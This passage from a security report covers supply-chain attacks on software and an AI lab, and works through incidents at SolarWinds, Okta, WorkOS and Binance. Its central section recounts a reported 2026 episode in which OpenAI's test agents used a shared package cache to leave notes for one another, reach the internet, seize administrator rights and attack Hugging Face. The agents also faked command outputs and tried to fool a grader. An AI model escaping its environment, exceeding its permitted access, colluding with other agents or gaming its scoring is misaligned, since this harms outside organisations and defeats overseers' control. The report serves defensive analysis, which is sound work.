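Attackers have also targeted AI software such as LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many AI models through one interface. According to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, LiteLLM's breach in 2026 began with a tampered security scanner and affected more than 2,500 organisations, reportedly including Mercor, a contractor discussed later. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how, in October, attackers used a leaked, unrevoked LiteLLM master key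 to steal repository tokens and publish a malicious package.

GitHub runs both npm and GitHub Actions. In July 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) described changes the company had made to both services to disrupt supply chain attacks and limit their impact. The attacks continued, and in November a program that spread through stolen tokens ran in more than 1,800 repositories and took build secrets and cloud credentials, according to *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026).

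### What recurs

In all four of the older cases, an outsider noticed the attack before the software's maker did, between 13 days and about nine months after it began. A lab that waits for its suppliers to warn it will often hear too late. These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because attacks that nobody has found aren't counted. Defenders caught the malicious Axios versions within hours, but automated builds can fetch a new package within minutes of its release.

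The intruders also tended to avoid places that people check. At SolarWinds and Codecov, they changed what customers received but not the reviewed source code. TechTarget reports that the XZ backdoor, too, was only in the packaged download.

Most of these intruders stole credentials, which often give access to the next organisation's systems. Removing the malicious package does not invalidate stolen credentials, and a single token left valid can let the intruders back in, as CrowdSec found.

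### What is different at an AI lab

A training program depends on a machine-learning framework, numerical libraries and precompiled code for the AI chips, each of which depends on other packages. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, adds web crawlers, data-cleaning tools and storage software to the list. One compromised Python package could silently change the training data. Precompiled code is harder to check because reviewers may never see its source.

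Research code also changes faster than product code. A researcher might install five new packages in an afternoon to try an idea and drop them the next day. This is risky because researchers often run experiments on machines that can read checkpoints, where an unreviewed package may be able to read the weights. An internal package cache gives the lab one place to block bad packages, though at OpenAI it also gave the agents a way out, as the next section describes.

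Opening a model file can also run malicious code, because some formats contain instructions as well as numbers, and the program that loads the file carries them out. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that in 2023 and early 2024, people downloaded shared models that could copy their data or install backdoors. Hugging Face lets developers sign their models, but few do, probably because managing the keys is laborious and signing slows uploads. A lab can avoid most of this danger by accepting only formats that store only data, such as safetensors, and converting other files on an isolated machine first.

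The lab's own checkpoints need protection against tampering as well as copying. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint and verifying the signature before the next stage of training. SolarWinds' remedy of building the same software several times and comparing the results would rarely work for checkpoints, because a second training run could cost as much as the first and would probably not produce identical weights.

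Attackers may also want a lab's code itself. In September 2026, security researchers got into an OpenAI code repository with help from Claude, a competitor's model (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*).

### What each defence would have stopped

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each defence would have prevented the attack or sharply limited the damage, if both the software's maker and its users had applied it.

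| Defence | SolarWinds | Codecov | CircleCI | XZ Utils | Axios | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build records | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Probably | No |
| Pinned versions and a waiting period | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Isolated builders | Probably | Partly | No | No | Probably | Partly |
| Two-person approval | No | No | Partly | Partly | Probably | Probably |
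| Short-lived credentials | No | Probably | Mostly | No | Partly | No |

A signed build record, or provenance, states which platform built a program, by what process and from what source. The main standard is SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), whose build levels are unrelated to RAND's security levels:

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record exists | Catches mistakes, but anyone can forge the record |
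| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from affecting each other and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

A provenance record helps only if the receiving machine checks it and rejects anything that doesn't match. This check would have caught Codecov's altered script at once, because the script had not come from the official build. SolarWinds is harder to judge because the intruders controlled the build platform. SLSA describes forgery at L3 as beyond most adversaries, but a Russian intelligence service with a year in the network may have been capable of it. With XZ Utils, a record tying the download to the repository would have exposed the difference between them. Jia Tan could then have put the whole backdoor in the repository, where more people might have seen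 it.

The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland argues that provenance would not have helped with Axios, because the malicious version came from the right publisher and a provenance record doesn't show whether publishers control their accounts. This is a good objection to checking only the publisher's name. But an SLSA record also names the build platform and the source, and at L3 a thief with a stolen publishing account would have to break into the build process as well. The objection fits TanStack better, because the official build published the malicious packages, so a record would have named the right project and process.

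A program's SLSA level also doesn't cover the packages inside it. A program built at L3 can contain a package built at L0, so a lab has to check each package separately. The levels exclude dependencies because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every supplier had reached it.

Pinning means naming the exact version of a package by its fingerprint, so that the build fails if the contents change. A waiting period makes builds ignore any version younger than, for example, a week. Together they would have kept the malicious version of Axios out of OpenAI's build, since the registry removed it within hours. Such rules need to cover laptops too. OpenAI had corrected the faulty build configuration by April 10, but the TanStack malware arrived on employees' devices in May. A week's waiting period would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious update went unnoticed for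 about nine months.

An isolated builder runs each build on a fresh machine with only the secrets and network access that build needs. OpenAI, for instance, could have run outside packages in one build and signed the finished app in another that used none. Isolation also limits what a malicious script can collect, which would have helped Codecov's customers. SolarWinds went further with its three environments, and comparing their outputs would probably have revealed the changed program. SLSA warns that such builders must be independent, because a flaw in software they share would let an attacker compromise them all.

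Requiring two people to approve each code change would not have stopped the intruders at SolarWinds or Codecov, who never submitted one for review. Two-person approval works better for releases and powerful credentials. A second maintainer would probably have questioned an unexpected release of Axios or TanStack, and CircleCI's intruder would have had more trouble if a colleague had needed to approve each production token. The second person has to be independent, and at XZ Utils the attacker had become one of the people trusted to approve changes. Labs face a similar problem when one copy of a model reviews another copy's changes, because the two may share the same blind spots, so a person should approve changes to the systems around the weights.

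Short-lived credentials expire within minutes or hours, and the build requests a new one each time it runs. With these, CircleCI would have had far less worth stealing, and it now recommends them to customers. Codecov's storage key would probably have expired before anyone found it. But short-lived credentials don't help when an attacker is inside the build while one is still valid, as when TeamPCP hijacked a short-lived token in the TanStack attack.

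No single defence does well in every column. If a lab could start with only two, short-lived credentials and pinned versions with a waiting period would be a good choice. Together they cover four of the six cases fairly well, and a lab can adopt them without waiting for its suppliers. They would have done little against SolarWinds, the only one of the six that investigators attribute to a leading state. A lab aiming for SL4 also needs isolated and independent builders.

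### The cost to research speed

Some of these defences probably save time over a few years. The UK's Ministry of Justice, a CircleCI customer, had to replace its stored secrets after the company was breached. The time to repair was 673 hours, or 28 days, according to the ministry's *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). Short-lived credentials would have spared the ministry much of this. A breach can also slow development in other ways. OpenAI restricted parts of its deployment process after the TanStack attack, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*.

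A waiting period of several days also fits within the roughly two weeks that RAND's SL1 allows for software updates. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but a second person should approve each exception because an attacker can label a malicious release as urgent.

Two-person approval takes much more staff time if a lab applies it everywhere. Suppose researchers and agents make 2,000 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every change would take 333 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 42 people. If only 100 of those changes affect software that runs near the weights, about two people could review them. A lab therefore has to decide which builds matter before it sets the rules.

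L3 is expensive at first because it usually requires significant changes to the build platform. SLSA recommends one shared platform instead of one for each team, which spreads the cost and leaves fewer systems to guard. But a flaw in the shared platform affects every team, so a lab might still want a second, independent builder for the few programs that handle weights.

It is hardest to avoid slowing down researchers who need both unreleased weights and the freedom to try new packages. A lab can let them install what they like on machines that cannot reach a valuable checkpoint, and allow only reviewed, pinned packages on machines that can. Some experiments will then wait a day or two for a package review. If the wait is much longer, researchers will be tempted to copy the checkpoint to a machine with looser rules, which would leave the lab with another copy of the weights to find.

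## How OpenAI's agents left their test environment through a package cache

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package cache to leave notes for one another, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. They also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this activity three times before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The cache and the test

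OpenAI trained and tested its models in a research environment that gave each run a container, an isolated computing space with a command line and other tools. Some tasks allowed filtered access to web pages. OpenAI intended others to run without internet access, but the agents still needed to install software, so it let them fetch packages from Artifactory, a package cache made by JFrog that OpenAI hosted on its own machines.

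According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Artifactory itself had internet access so that it could download packages. This gave the agents the same two-link path out as the file relay in the worked example. Many runs also used the same Artifactory credential, so a login didn't show which agent had logged in. METR adds that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents in different containers could see traces of one another, although OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) nevertheless called the setup a "highly isolated environment".

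OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a piece of software and must exploit it and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models. METR estimates that about 95% of them used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents and never planned to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is publicly available.

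### Notes, internet access and administrator rights

The trouble began in ordinary training on May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but accidentally left a file there. On May 12, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone else had it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun to leave their own.

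On May 26, agents reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what they had read in the notes. The same day, agents in an unrelated run that had filtered web access found six Hugging Face credentials exposed online. They used the credentials to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI found no connection between this episode and the July attack, but agents were already using other people's accounts more than six weeks before anyone outside the company knew.

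On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym obtained administrator rights on Artifactory and created two administrator accounts of their own. Within three days they were running their own code on the server. This was potentially more serious than internet access, because research machines install the software that a package cache supplies. Agents tried to exploit this on July 9, when they replaced a trusted software image in the cache with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the altered image.

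### A repair that lasted less than two days

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found an unauthorised account and signs that someone had taken over the server. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version early on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new research runs, blocked the known route to administrator rights and reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild also happened to erase the notes. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, and it restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

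The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest runs that METR examined had started. By that afternoon, agents were exchanging notes through Artifactory again, using a new method.

The repair closed the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to reopen the path. JFrog later listed eight flaws that it credited OpenAI with finding (Willison, 2026). If OpenAI had cut either connection, the agents would have needed a different route, however many flaws Artifactory had.

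Rebuilding the server also did not change the model. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the notes and the internet route existed, so it had probably learned that Artifactory was worth exploring. Anyone who repairs a system after an agent has exploited it should expect the same model to try it again.

One of OpenAI's other defences worked briefly. On July 9, an agent broke out of its container, took over the virtual machine around it and tried to contact the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then went through Artifactory, which those controls allowed. The network controls were not an independent layer in RAND's sense, because they relied on a server that the agents could manipulate.

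### Hugging Face, July 11 to 13

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. They first needed a more convenient base than Artifactory, so on July 9 they took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had put online without requiring a login. The application ran CyberGym, a test closely related to ExploitGym. Modal's own platform was unaffected. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them in the notes.

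Early on July 11, agents used this access to obtain credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they ran code on one of its data-processing machines. From that machine, they gained administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process users' datasets. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They changed another repository and triggered an automated build, but the change never reached released software.

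Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, several of which together revealed the intrusion. The last action Hugging Face could recover came on the afternoon of July 13, about 58 hours after the agents first obtained production credentials. The company closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. Because the attack had run over a weekend, it also changed its alerting so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

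Hugging Face published this account on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines instead.

### OpenAI's own cluster, July 19

By July 13, agents had also turned back to OpenAI's network, and that day they stole the key Artifactory used to sign credentials so they could make their own administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the cache. They used it to make a new administrator credential, and Artifactory accepted it, so the stolen secret was still working long after the theft, as had also happened at CrowdSec.

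A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials at 12:03 UTC on July 19. It was just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI's table of events shows how much the agents did after the alert:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 secrets from the service that stores OpenAI's cloud credentials |
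| 15:59 | Agents take over a machine underneath their containers |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:34 | An agent solves its assigned hacking task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The 956 secrets included Artifactory's own keys, as well as credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. During the same run, the agents became administrators of the research cluster. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a few internal systems to internet traffic. The alert came early enough that a prompt response could have prevented much of this, but five and a half hours passed before anyone began to stop the runs.

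In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that held the agents' notes. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely and later removed Artifactory from the research environment. It then redesigned the network and wrote new rules for alerts and shutdowns, which later sections describe.

OpenAI still didn't know that it was behind the attack on Hugging Face. On July 17 it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its own data. On July 20, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked for help revoking them, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.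 OpenAI announced this the next day.

Because of the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

### Why earlier warnings didn't stop the agents

OpenAI had three chances to step in before its agents ran code at Hugging Face on July 11.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Days left |
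|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response | About 46 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange notes and move through the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | 14 |
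| July 4–5 | Artifactory failed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator rights | They repaired the server, and tests resumed on July 7 | 6 |

The decision on June 27 to let the run continue is the hardest to defend, because the responders had correctly worked out what the agents were doing. OpenAI hasn't explained the decision. A likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked normal. A lab that runs such tests needs to give its responders a list of permitted targets, so that they can immediately tell an attack on an assigned target from an attack on something else, such as the package cache.

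By July 5, two groups had seen the notes, one team in May and the on-call responders in June. But the leaders responsible for the July response didn't realise that the notes existed or mattered. They quickly dealt with a compromised server, then restarted the same kind of test. If they had known that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents working together, they would have had good reason to keep the model switched off too. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter summary published the same day, it accepts slightly more blame and says "should have".

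OpenAI also had monitors that read the reasoning its models write as they work, but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible but flattering, because OpenAI made the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. It also assumes that the team would have acted on the alert, but the run continued after the team received an earlier alert two weeks before the breach.

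All of the main alarms came at weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. June 27 and July 4 were Saturdays, and July 5 and July 19 were Sundays. No public evidence shows that thin staffing affected OpenAI's decisions. But agents don't slow down at weekends, so a lab that runs them then needs people on duty with the authority to stop them.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four patterns in its agents' behaviour that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting one another's goals.

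The cheating came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and training makes any behaviour that scores well more likely, including cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the agents probed the systems around them more and more as the run went on, especially when a tool they were supposed to use was missing or broken.

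The tasks that agents discussed in their notes were mostly ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the 898 in ExploitGym but 93% of those discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Time may explain part of the difference, since an agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it carries on and has longer to discover the notes. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when it allowed them more reasoning. Either way, agents need an acceptable way to give up, and OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping.

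Some of the 198 tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's figures, because its models had solved 78% of the tasks at least once. The creators' estimate may be too high, or some of OpenAI's recorded successes may have come from unintended methods. OpenAI's version of the test wouldn't have detected such methods, because it checked only whether the agent had the right flag.

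OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. It believes the unauthorised communication arose because the models generalised this behaviour to whatever shared system they could find.

Agents influenced one another once they were in contact. One recognised that running code at Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead after another agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the notes for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents refused to take part. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human and none that tried, so a lab can't count on its agents to report one another.

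OpenAI's own timeline makes it hard to accept the company's claim that the incident was an outlier requiring a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Agents ran into impossible tasks by accident on May 8 and May 12, got online through Artifactory in May and again in July, and took over the server in both June and July. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. All three conditions seem to have been common in OpenAI's research environment by the summer.

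The missing safeguards made matters worse. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and surrounding software that its public products use. This simple measure reduced their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents in the attack, and even one may be enough to cause a breach if agents can share what they find.

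### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face agree on the main events but not on the agents' goal. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's July statement gave the same explanation. METR and its non-profit collaborator, Redwood Research, concluded that most agents were pursuing a different goal.

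By the time of the attack, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of them, and as finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. METR didn't check these classifications closely, but OpenAI's August summary is largely consistent with METR's conclusion. The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and passed.

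The agents already had the answers when they went after outside systems, in the vague hope of finding something useful about how OpenAI would judge them. A lab therefore can't protect itself from agents like these just by keeping the answers out of reach.

The accounts also differ on whether agents falsified records of their own actions. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it received contained commands or results that agents had faked, always in small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR, but neither organisation explains this. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that a capable agent can alter any record made on a machine it controls.

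Hugging Face's account of the damage is the most reassuring. It recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the two hacking tests. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the cloud service, it asked only for a simulation. OpenAI's longer list of machines, credentials and code repositories is consistent with this account, because Hugging Face was reporting on harm to its customers and the agents had the access to do much more than they did.

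METR's report is the best check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI limited what it could cover. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and looked almost entirely at the period from July 7 to 13. Their remit excluded the extent of the security damage, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where noted. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out deception by the model.

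OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR reports that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. One agent also reasoned that the user had authorised only the target server, which suggests that the instructions set some limits on where it could go.

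Investigators with legal powers may learn more. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Whether the agents reached any weights

OpenAI does not list model weights among the things its agents reached inside the company. But neither the technical report nor OpenAI's two public statements say that the agents couldn't have reached them. OpenAI did state that the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, but that doesn't cover the weights of an unreleased model. METR can't say whether the weights were within reach, because it didn't examine the events of July 19.

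OpenAI also locked down the model's checkpoints, encrypting the model and restricting researchers' access to it. This is poor evidence of whether the company feared a theft, because a company that only wanted to make sure nobody ran the model again would do the same. The lockdown kept METR from querying the model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't query it either.

One reason to think the weights were safe is that the cluster the agents controlled supported their virtual machines, which are usually separate from the inference servers. But OpenAI later removed copies of the checkpoints from their "original research locations", so at least some had been in research storage rather than a special vault. OpenAI has named only a few of the 956 secrets, and the rest could have included a credential for that storage.

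OpenAI could probably settle most of this from its own records by checking which systems each of the 956 secrets gave access to, whether any of those systems held a checkpoint, and whether the storage logs show anyone reading the checkpoint files between July 19 and the lockdown. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help verify what the agents did on its network, so CrowdStrike may already have checked. Neither company has published findings on this.

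## Securing monitoring tools, business software and building equipment

OpenAI could rebuild its package cache within about a day because engineers ran the server and knew what it was for. Few companies could do the same for a camera, a sales tool or a cooling controller. Intruders have used many kinds of these systems, mostly at companies that don't train AI models. The evidence is much better for business software than for building equipment.

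### Why these systems are overlooked

These systems are neglected mostly because people outside the security team own or run them. The sales department buys its own customer database, the facilities team buys the cameras, and a landlord may run the cooling. They judge a system by whether it does its job, so they can miss a serious security flaw in a camera that still records video.

Operators also install updates late, sometimes for good reasons. Restarting a cooling controller can interrupt cooling, so they wait for planned maintenance. Building equipment can stay in service for 15 years or more, and its maker may stop supplying updates before it is retired.

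Laptops and servers usually run endpoint protection, software that watches a machine for signs of an intruder. Most cameras and controllers can't run it because their owners can't install software on them. Defenders can detect an intruder on one of these devices only by monitoring its network traffic.

Engineers pay plenty of attention to monitoring tools as a source of information, but not as a risk. These tools have to collect data from almost every machine, so they either hold credentials for those machines or have a small program, called a sensor, running on each. Orion, the SolarWinds product that Russian intelligence altered, was one such tool. Secrets also end up in logs by accident, for example when a failing program writes the password it was using into an error message.

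### Support desks and an analytics vendor

Okta runs login systems for other companies. Its support staff often asked customers for recordings of browser sessions. These recordings can contain session tokens, which prove that a user has already logged in. From September 28 to October 17, 2023, an intruder could read these files in Okta's support system. In its root-cause report of November 2023, Okta traced the access to a support account whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. The intruder took files from 134 customers and used tokens in the files to take over sessions at five of them.

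1Password, an Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on September 29, but Okta found the compromised account only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave it an IP address to search for on October 13. Okta disabled the account, blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops and tightened its monitoring of the support system.

Cloudflare, a network company, was also among the five, and its account, *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024), describes how a support file led to a wider intrusion. After the Okta breach, Cloudflare failed to replace one token and three account passwords because it believed that nobody used them. In November, an intruder used them to get into its internal wiki, bug database and source code. The intruder also tried and failed to reach a server connected to a new data centre in São Paulo. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and returned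 the data centre's equipment to the manufacturers for inspection.

OpenAI had a less serious breach through Mixpanel, which analysed how people used the website for OpenAI's developer platform. According to OpenAI's notice of November 26, 2025, Mixpanel discovered on November 9 that an attacker had exported a dataset, and gave OpenAI a copy on November 25. The dataset held names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no passwords, keys or conversations. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its vendors. The attacker couldn't have reached OpenAI's own systems with this data alone, but it would help someone write a convincing fake message to a developer.

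In September 2026, outside researchers got into OpenAI's code repository through its public help forum, a system few people would have expected to expose a lab's code. They began with a flaw in the forum's software, then used a weakness in OpenAI's login system to take over several employees' accounts. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that they needed less than 72 hours. They were doing authorised research and stopped after a harmless test. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after they reported the problem.

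### A sales tool that anyone could reach

WorkOS sells login and user-management software to companies. Its sales and support staff looked up customers in an internal tool that combined data from several systems. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an AI agent first got into this tool on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. The records included contact details, account histories, excerpts from sales calls and Slack conversations, and data on how customers used WorkOS's products.

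The agent didn't need to be very capable. WorkOS had unintentionally left the tool open to the internet, and it accepted a predictable credential meant only for software development. It also didn't limit how fast one user could request records. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with better basic protections, but hadn't yet moved this one. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system only after the copying had finished.

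WorkOS took the tool off the internet the same day and replaced the credentials of connected services. On October 31, it blocked access from the internet to every tool it had built for internal use, as described in Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). Blocking access was probably the most valuable change because it also protects tools with undiscovered flaws. WorkOS has since begun testing its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the AI hacking framework behind the agent.

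WorkOS at first took the incident for an attack. Its *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on November 2, linked the incident to a wider rise in intrusions by AI agents. A security researcher then came forward and explained that the agent had escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity benchmark. An outside forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the agent was almost certainly the researcher's.

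It is less certain whether the agent really escaped. The logs can show what it did at WorkOS but not what the researcher intended, and anyone who had taken customer records without permission would have a good reason to call it an accident. Bot Mutiny points out that WorkOS hasn't said how the agent got out, which model it used or what safeguards the researcher had in place. WorkOS also has only the researcher's word that the data is gone. The tool needs much the same protection either way, because a criminal could have got in just as easily.

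### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies involvement. Within a day, Binance suggested in its *Security Incident Update* that the hackers had got in through an engineer's laptop. On November 3, it added "compromised internal AI tooling" to the list of causes, as Greig reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026).

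The operation began in June, when an engineer downloaded malware while trying to install a popular AI coding tool. Binance detected the malware and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who else worked on the team. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and had him download a test assignment containing malware, which Binance's endpoint protection missed. On October 20, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to send transactions through the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

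The AI tool's part was therefore smaller than some coverage suggests. Constantin (2026) opens *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. The article's details show that the tool helped them reach two developers' computers, and that they used stolen credentials for the rest of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the tool was the only new element and that no other step required AI.

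None of these accounts explains what the tool did or what permissions it had. It might have held credentials for colleagues' machines or been able to run code on them. Either would give it the same role as the dashboard in the worked example. A lab's map should include any AI assistant that can read code, answer questions about internal systems and make changes for many employees, with an arrow from the assistant to everything it can change. Tools from other companies belong on the map too. Vercel, a web infrastructure company, traced a breach in April 2026 to another company's AI tool that one of its employees used, according to Alger (2026), in *Vercel Breach Originated From an Employee’s AI Tool*.

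Binance rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, retired the stolen credentials and tightened its controls on employees' devices. It also admitted that it lost time during the theft because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke access.

### Cameras as a target and as a way in

Verkada sells security cameras that customers manage through its online service. In March 2021, hackers got into a server that Verkada's support team used for bulk maintenance of customers' cameras. There they found credentials that let them into customers' accounts without the usual login checks. Bloomberg reported that the hackers could watch about 150,000 cameras in hospitals, jails, schools and companies including Tesla. Verkada later concluded that the hackers had viewed video from fewer than 100 customers.

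The hackers had access for about two days, and Verkada learned of it only after the hackers contacted the press. It then disabled all its internal administrator accounts and hired outside investigators. The hackers could also run commands on some of the cameras, which sit inside customers' networks, but Verkada found no sign that they had used this to reach other systems on those networks. Cloudflare, one of the customers, disconnected its cameras. It explained that being on its office network gave a device no special access to its internal systems, so a hacked camera wouldn't have been much use to an intruder.

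In March 2025, the security company S-RM described a case in which the ransomware group Akira used a webcam to encrypt a company's files. Akira was already inside the company's network and had tried to encrypt the files on a Windows server, but endpoint protection blocked the attempt. Akira then looked for other devices on the network and found a webcam with known flaws. The webcam couldn't run endpoint protection and nobody was monitoring its traffic, but it could reach the company's shared files, so the group encrypted them from there.

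Akira entered through the company's remote-access system and had stolen data before it used the webcam. Some retellings give the impression that the webcam was the way in, but Akira used it to get around a defence that had worked. A fix for the webcam's flaws was available, and S-RM's main advice was to keep such devices on a network that can't reach servers or users' computers.

### The casino fish tank

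Speakers on the security of connected devices often tell a story about hackers who stole a casino's list of wealthy gamblers through a thermometer in a fish tank. The story comes from Darktrace, a company that sells software for detecting intrusions, and the later of its two versions claims more than the earlier one.

In a 2017 report, Darktrace described an unnamed North American casino with a new fish tank that used sensors to control temperature, salinity and feeding. The casino had tried to keep the tank's traffic separate from its business network. Darktrace's software detected that the tank's system had sent about 10 gigabytes to a device in Finland, far more than any other machine in the casino had sent to an unusual destination. The written case study didn't identify the data.

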